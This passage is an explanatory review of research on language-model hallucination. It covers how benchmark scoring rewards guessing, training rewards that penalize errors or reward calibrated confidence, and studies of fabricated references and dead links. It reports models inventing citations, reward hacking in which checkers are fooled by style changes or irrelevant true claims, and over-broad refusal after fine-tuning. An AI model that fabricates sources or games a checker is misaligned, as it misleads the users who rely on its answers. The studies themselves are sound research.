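
The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore earn some credit but score lower than a response containing a hallucination.

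Three of the binary benchmarks also use language models for some of the grading, such as deciding whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Automatic judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards guessing.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that this doesn't measure hallucination. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, it has no calibration error when all its answers are wrong and the largest possible error when they are all right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

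The survey is small and covers leaderboards selected for their influence rather than at random. HELM includes hundreds of other tests, and some of them accept an abstention. One question in a test of social bias is who planted a bomb, given only a description of two people who fled the scene. The correct answer is that this can't be known. Popular benchmarks also change quickly, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025.

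### A less accurate model with far fewer errors

Accuracy alone can hide a lot about a model's performance. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once with the original questions and once with an added statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

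| Model and instructions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring unstated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring unstated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When the scoring was unstated, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. Figures OpenAI published earlier in the GPT-5 system card show the same pattern, with 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate for o4-mini, and 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate for GPT-5-mini.

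GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained, not because it knew less, since it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when told to guess. It also seems to have abstained on questions it would mostly have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62% more of the test, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave without the instruction.

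### Stating the scoring rule in the question

An open rubric is a test question that includes its scoring rule. Human exams often work this way. OpenAI lists several that deduct points for wrong answers or used to, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and notes that candidates know the rule in advance.

If a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model that often abstains will outscore one that usually guesses when the penalty is high, but not when it is zero. A developer could fairly complain that the penalty was arbitrary. Open rubrics state the penalty in every question, so one model can do best at all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

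Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make developers more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The researchers ran the queries in February 2026 using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

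The table shows each model's average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
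| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is the accuracy. When the scoring was unstated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also removed many errors. The error rate is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by 10 points.

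When the question stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

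The result with no penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule in that condition told models never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two attempts instead of withholding inconsistent answers. The small gains in accuracy therefore come from a second attempt, not from abstaining.

Most of the incentive also seems to come from the penalty itself, not from stating it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score even when the question didn't mention the penalty. A penalty of just over half a point would have been enough for all four. Stating the penalty also let models adjust before they answered, which raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

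Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was instructed to guess, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. Without that instruction, Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions, and the others had left few unanswered. The models ran with default settings and different amounts of computation, so the table does not rank them fairly.

### How scores reach the model

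OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark score changes a model only if developers act on it.

One mechanism is selection, since developers who adopt a change to a model only when it raises accuracy will tend to reject methods such as the consistency check. Kalai and colleagues don't document a case of a developer rejecting a method for this reason. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

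Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly, because it can use a benchmark's scoring rule as the reward. In many versions, training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for that question and less probable if it is below. Suppose a model abstains in 30% of its attempts at a question, answers correctly in 7% and answers wrongly in 63%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.07. Right answers are 0.93 above the average, while abstentions and wrong answers are both 0.07 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

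If the model never answers a question correctly, every attempt earns zero and the question has no effect on training in this scheme. The model would therefore learn to stop abstaining on questions that it sometimes guesses correctly. It may also stop abstaining on questions it never gets right, depending on how far the habit of guessing spreads.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that rewarding only correct answers can make models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. They trained four open models, with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an error or a refusal. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a necessary number missing. Every model refused fewer of these after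 training. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

The loss extended beyond mathematics. One test set contained factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, the four models refused between 1% and 16% of them.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

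| Model and training | Word problems (%) | Factual questions (%) | Competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, standard | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 85 | 99 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 79 | 70 | 75 |

Accuracy on solvable math problems usually fell by no more than 5 points, though it fell by up to 10 points on a set of only 40 problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. When they made up 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

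These results are strong evidence that a 0/1 reward can eliminate refusals, but weaker evidence that the remedy would work for references. The text of a problem with a missing number shows that it can't be solved. A request for a source usually looks the same whether or not the model has learned the paper, so the model would have to recognize that it hasn't. Shi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on solvable mathematics, so they did not check whether the model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions had started refusing answerable ones too.

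### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of cases. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary information. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

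The researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy but generally made them abstain even less.

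*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't explicitly abstain when it isn't. This is consistent with the evidence that fine-tuning can leave a model's internal signal of ignorance intact but stop it from affecting the answer.

One of the two reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* was trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of a 0/1 reward. The Tülu 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Overall, post-training improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. But the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, made abstention worse.

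### Whether the habit carries over to references

None of the ten benchmarks in the survey was designed to test whether the works a model cites exist. So benchmark scoring can explain invented references only if a model that learns to guess on mathematics or science questions also guesses when a user asks for a source.

There is some evidence that a model's tendency to guess on one kind of task carries over to others. Training on mathematics made Shi and colleagues' models refuse fewer factual questions, which are closer to requests for references than math problems are. GPT-5-mini, which was cautious on SimpleQA, also had the lowest rate of false references in Naser's audit, although one model can't establish a pattern.

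The best evidence against a direct effect on fabricated citations comes from Tülu models that both *AbstentionBench* and Naboulsi tested. *AbstentionBench* found that the last stage of training made the models abstain less often on unanswerable questions. In Naboulsi's experiment, that stage did not increase fabricated citations, which had risen mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

Binary scoring could still have had an indirect effect, because developers also use benchmark scores to choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning. But they might instead choose those examples because users want answers that follow instructions, and Naboulsi's data can't separate the two explanations. He makes a related criticism of Kalai and colleagues, who name both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate them experimentally.

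Binary scoring also can't explain why Claude Opus 4.8 declined so many of the biomedical prompts that most other models always answered. Developers generally report results on many of the same benchmarks, so a difference this large must come partly from other training choices.

The IFEval benchmark rewards features that a program can check, such as length or the number of highlighted sections. If a similar test asked for five references, a model could earn full credit by inventing all five, but would fail if it answered, "I know of only three."

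### Tests that already penalize errors

Error penalties are an old idea, and some current tests use them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. As Kalai and colleagues note, this scoring rewards a guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, which may be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

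*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers. Its prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than getting an answer wrong. The test grades incorrect answers, partial answers and unattempted questions separately. A partial answer is accurate but lacks the right level of detail, so a similar test for references could distinguish an incomplete entry from a false one. But the prompt doesn't specify how much better it is to abstain than to make an error. A model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty for an error is 1 and abstain if it is 3.

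OpenAI argues that models still guess despite such tests because a few tests of hallucination have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Its preprint contrasts this with the overuse of "Certainly!" at the start of answers. A single test can correct that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks, whereas abstaining lowers its score on most of them. OpenAI therefore wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, instead of leaving the problem to specialist tests.

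This reply is plausible, but it is about how developers weigh different scores, and there is little evidence on how they do this. A developer could give one hallucination test more weight than ten accuracy tests.

### Users who state no threshold

People who ask a chatbot for sources seldom say how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues concede that test questions with no stated scoring rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and still guess when it doesn't, and tests that always state the penalty wouldn't reveal this. They suggest that tests with unstated rules could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be. Making up the meaning of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. But assigning a penalty to every kind of harm would be difficult.

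Users may also dislike it when a model declines to answer, as the raters did in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. A chatbot that left 63% of questions unanswered, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, might lose users to one that guessed, at least until those users noticed the errors. Developers would then have a commercial reason to reward guessing even if every benchmark penalized it.

A model can express doubt without refusing to answer. It could give a title and warn that it may have the wrong authors, or describe a finding and suggest where to search for the source. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such answers don't fit clearly into their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining. For references, these partial answers may be more useful than "I don't know", because a reader can check a doubtful title in seconds.

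### Objections about inevitability and search

Few researchers seem to have challenged the scoring argument directly. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) accept it as one of several causes of hallucination, but claim that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they list every possible model alongside every possible question, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on.

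The proof counts any response other than the correct one as a hallucination, so an abstention would count as one too, just as binary scoring counts it as an error. In another proof, about whether computer programs ever stop running, a model can answer only yes or no. These results show that no model can answer every question correctly, but they don't refute OpenAI's reply that a model can abstain.

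A more practical objection is that a model that can look up every paper may rarely need to guess. OpenAI replies that the proof about binary scoring also applies to models with search, because guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails. For references, search may change the kind of error. A model that finds no paper supporting a claim can cite the closest one it found. That paper exists, and every field in the citation may be correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim. A grader that checks only whether the paper exists would give the citation full credit.

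## What happens when the reward depends on being right

If rewards make models guess, changing the reward should change how often they guess. Researchers have trained models with rewards that deduct points for errors, favour honest reports of confidence or check answers against documents. They tested the models on factual questions, mathematics problems and long answers, but not on references. Others have tested references and links, but they gave models search or a checking tool instead of changing the training.

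### Deducting points for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models with two different rewards and kept the rest of the training the same. Both rewards give 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An abstention earns −1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

Suppose a model abstains in one attempt at a question and answers wrongly in another. Under the first reward, both attempts score −1, so neither is above the average and training favours neither. Under the second reward, the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention. If the answer had been right, the average would have been 0.5 and training would have discouraged the abstention. The second reward therefore pushes a model to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong and answer those it tends to get right.

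The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one set of short factual questions and tested both models on that set and three others. The table shows the average results when the models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, abstention scores −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
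| Llama, abstention scores 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, abstention scores −1 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, abstention scores 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The models almost stopped abstaining when an abstention scored the same as an error. Llama's accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the second reward than with the first, but its error rate was 42.8 points lower, so it avoided about seven and a half errors for each right answer it lost. Qwen avoided about six.

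Rewarding models for abstaining gave a worse trade-off between errors and right answers. In a test where Llama could read retrieved web pages, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of errors but also 6.1 points of right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. In that paper, moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

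Wei and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, and their results support the argument that example answers can teach a model to guess. When they fine-tuned Llama on the correct answers to the training questions, it stopped abstaining. Its error rate rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. They then sampled 256 answers to each question and, where none was right, changed the example answer to "I don't know". Training on these examples cut the error rate to 33.5%, but accuracy fell further, to 19.9%.

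Training on the changed examples also led a model to say "I don't know" too broadly. It declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained with the second reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

The penalty of 1 also fixes the model's threshold for answering at 50%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that using a different penalty for errors generally requires retraining the model or choosing another one.

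### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give a confidence with each answer and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward simplifies to:

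p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model states its confidence as q, and its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. With a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% confidence gets 0.09 on average, while one that states 90% gets −0.27.

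Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Some other measures of confidence allow this even when combined with the reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, for example, a model that is 50% sure of its answer and says so earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

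Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared their reward with the usual reward for correctness alone.

| Reward | Right (%) | Calibration error | Right, six other tests (%) | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
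| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar tests, the usual reward made calibration worse, and the new reward roughly halved the base model's calibration error. A different prompt can't explain most of the difference, because asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error on the original task from 0.37 to 0.34.

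This reward has no separate option for abstaining, so the model gave about as many wrong answers as before. On the original task, 37.9% of its answers were not correct, compared with 37.0% under the usual reward. But its stated confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong. A model trained this way on references might still invent one but add that it is only 10% likely to be real. That would help a reader who sees the number and acts on it, or a developer who hides references below some confidence threshold. However, the model's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

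### Whether the old reward caused the errors

Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, so their comparison is strong evidence that the reward can control how often a model abstains. It is weaker evidence that models make errors in the first place because they are rewarded for guessing.

Before the training, Llama got 53.1% of the questions wrong from memory. The reward that punished abstention raised this by 10.2 points, while the other reward lowered it by 32.6. Most of the difference between the two trained models therefore comes from errors Llama made before either reward was applied. Rewards in Llama's earlier training may have caused some of these errors, but this experiment can't show that. When Llama could read retrieved pages, the reward that punished abstention lowered errors instead, from 54.1% to 47.7%, because accuracy rose by more than abstention fell.

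A remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as a spelling checker does for misspellings. The second reward turned many of Llama's wrong answers into abstentions, but it didn't supply the missing facts, since Llama answered slightly fewer questions correctly from memory than before. The errors had required both a gap in the model's knowledge and a tendency to answer anyway, and the reward changed only the tendency.

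The results show that these models could tell, to some extent, when they did not know an answer. When Llama abstained on half the questions, it lost about 3% of its right answers and 61% of its wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have removed equal shares of both. It is uncertain whether this would work for a list of references, because the model would have to judge its knowledge of each paper separately.

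### Rewards based on documents

Long answers don't have a simple answer key, so developers need another way to check them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tian and others used automatic fact checks to create preference pairs in 2023. A program compared a model's answers with reference documents, and training favoured the more accurate answer in each pair. But the developer collects the pairs in advance, so the checks don't cover new errors the model starts to make during training.

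Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, instead checked new answers throughout training. They found that rewarding accuracy alone made answers shorter and less detailed. An answer with a single true claim scores 100%, higher than the 90% for an answer with 45 true claims out of 50. The same reward applied to references would favour a list of one famous paper over a list of 20 papers with one mistake.

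Rewarding detail as well did not fully solve the problem. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed, but most of it had nothing to do with the question.

They therefore used a reward with three parts:

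reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × J

F is the number of claims that the documents support, and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if an automatic judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. a and b are the weights on the last two parts. Across six tests, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the number of true claims rose by 23%. But J makes the reward depend on the judge's preferences again, so a judge that favors citations could still reward a model for adding them.

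*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A language model checked each answer against retrieved web pages, and the answer earned 1 point if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, although the paper gives two different starting rates for its larger model, 76.2% and 61.9%. On short questions, that model's wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

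Training with this reward lowered scores on a test of general chat by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a graded reward based on the proportion of true claims. The researchers suggest that graded rewards are easier to exploit, because a model can gain a little credit by changing its style in ways that mislead the checker.

An answer of "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the trained model from abstaining on everything. The researchers also stopped training if any score for general ability fell by more than 10%.

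A checker that looks only for contradictions could give full credit to an invented reference, such as "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys", attributed to Shetty, Meistrich and Lipshultz, because nobody has published a web page stating that they did not write it. It could catch a corrupted citation, but only if the search retrieved the correct record. A checker that required positive evidence would catch more fabrications, but it would also penalize references to real papers that the search missed.

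Rewards for search agents (models that search in several steps before answering) have mostly the same limits. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing a question according to its difficulty. The researchers first measure how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets the question right. Refusing earns about 0.2 if that version succeeds 80% of the time, and about 0.9 if it succeeds 10% of the time. The method then adjusts these rewards during training, because the agent could otherwise learn to refuse too often. But the reward for being right depends on the final answer, so an agent could earn full credit for a correct answer while citing a page that doesn't support it.

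None of these rewards depends on whether a cited page supports its claim. Leung and colleagues compared judges that could supply such a reward, but measured the judges' accuracy, not their effect on a model trained with them.

### Checking links after a search

Search gives a model real pages to cite, but models don't always cite the pages they found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch, examined links from ten systems with search. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links failed to open. Some of these pages had once existed, but between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and probably never worked, though the archive is incomplete.

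Systems that did more research were not always more reliable. The two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their links by this measure, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's deep research system accounts for most of the difference. It gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3% seem invented. OpenAI's gave 41, of which 3.5% seem invented.

For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, none of the failed links had an archive record. This suggests that the models wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, though the researchers could not inspect the systems' inner workings.

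Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions.

| Model | Links that failed before (%) | Links that failed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher. In a separate count of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 1.8% were probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of each model's links, often because websites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for GPT-5.1, its failure rate rises by about 2 percentage points.

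A model must also act on what the tool finds. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5% still failed.

The models may also have given fewer links when they had to check them. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question in the main test, which did not include the tool, and 11.1 with the tool. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4, and Gemini's from 10.7 to 9.7. The comparison is rough because the main test used five times as many questions. Fewer links could be an improvement if the models dropped the weakest ones, but the researchers did not compare the quality of those that remained.

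### Correcting the fields

A working link is weak evidence that the rest of a reference is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field.

Search did not make up for what the models had not memorized. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Yet each model searched for more than 97% of the recent papers. The models often seem to have found a paper but reported its details incorrectly, perhaps because they filled in some fields from memory.

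Most of the errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper. For authors, the scoring required only the first author's surname to match. When the researchers required every surname to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

The researchers then looked up each paper in publishers' databases and had the models revise their entries against the official record. Accuracy rose to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude used the database themselves while writing the entries, they introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct fields, and their combined accuracy rose only from 80.9% to 85.3%. Finishing the search before asking a model to revise therefore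 seems safer.

An ordinary user would probably see smaller gains. The lookup started from the links and DOIs in the researchers' records, so it usually began with the right paper, while a user might have only a title. The researchers also built part of their answer key with the same lookup tool, which makes the corrected entries more likely to match the key.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

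Neither correction method tested whether the cited source supports the claim. The link study cites several earlier tests that did. In one from 2023, even the best models lacked complete support for their claims half the time. Another put the citation accuracy of several deep research systems between 78% and 94%. In a third, from 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests define support differently, so their results don't show a trend.

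Rewarding models for citing works that exist could make this problem worse. If a real reference earns 1 point, an invented one loses 1 and giving none earns 0, a model that hasn't learned a source for a claim scores highest by citing a famous paper on a related subject. Training would then replace fabricated citations with real ones that don't support the claim. No experiment described here has measured this effect in references, but the answer about Leon Wildes shows how a model can pass a check with true statements that don't answer the question.

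Checking support during training is becoming faster. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a program to verify claims, and cut its time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

Access to the papers may be a harder problem. In the larger of the two tests by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, websites blocked automated access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links, and most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. A developer would have to decide how to reward a citation that the checker can't read. Full credit could teach a model to cite papers behind paywalls whether or not they supported the claim, while no credit could teach it to avoid those papers even when one was the best source.
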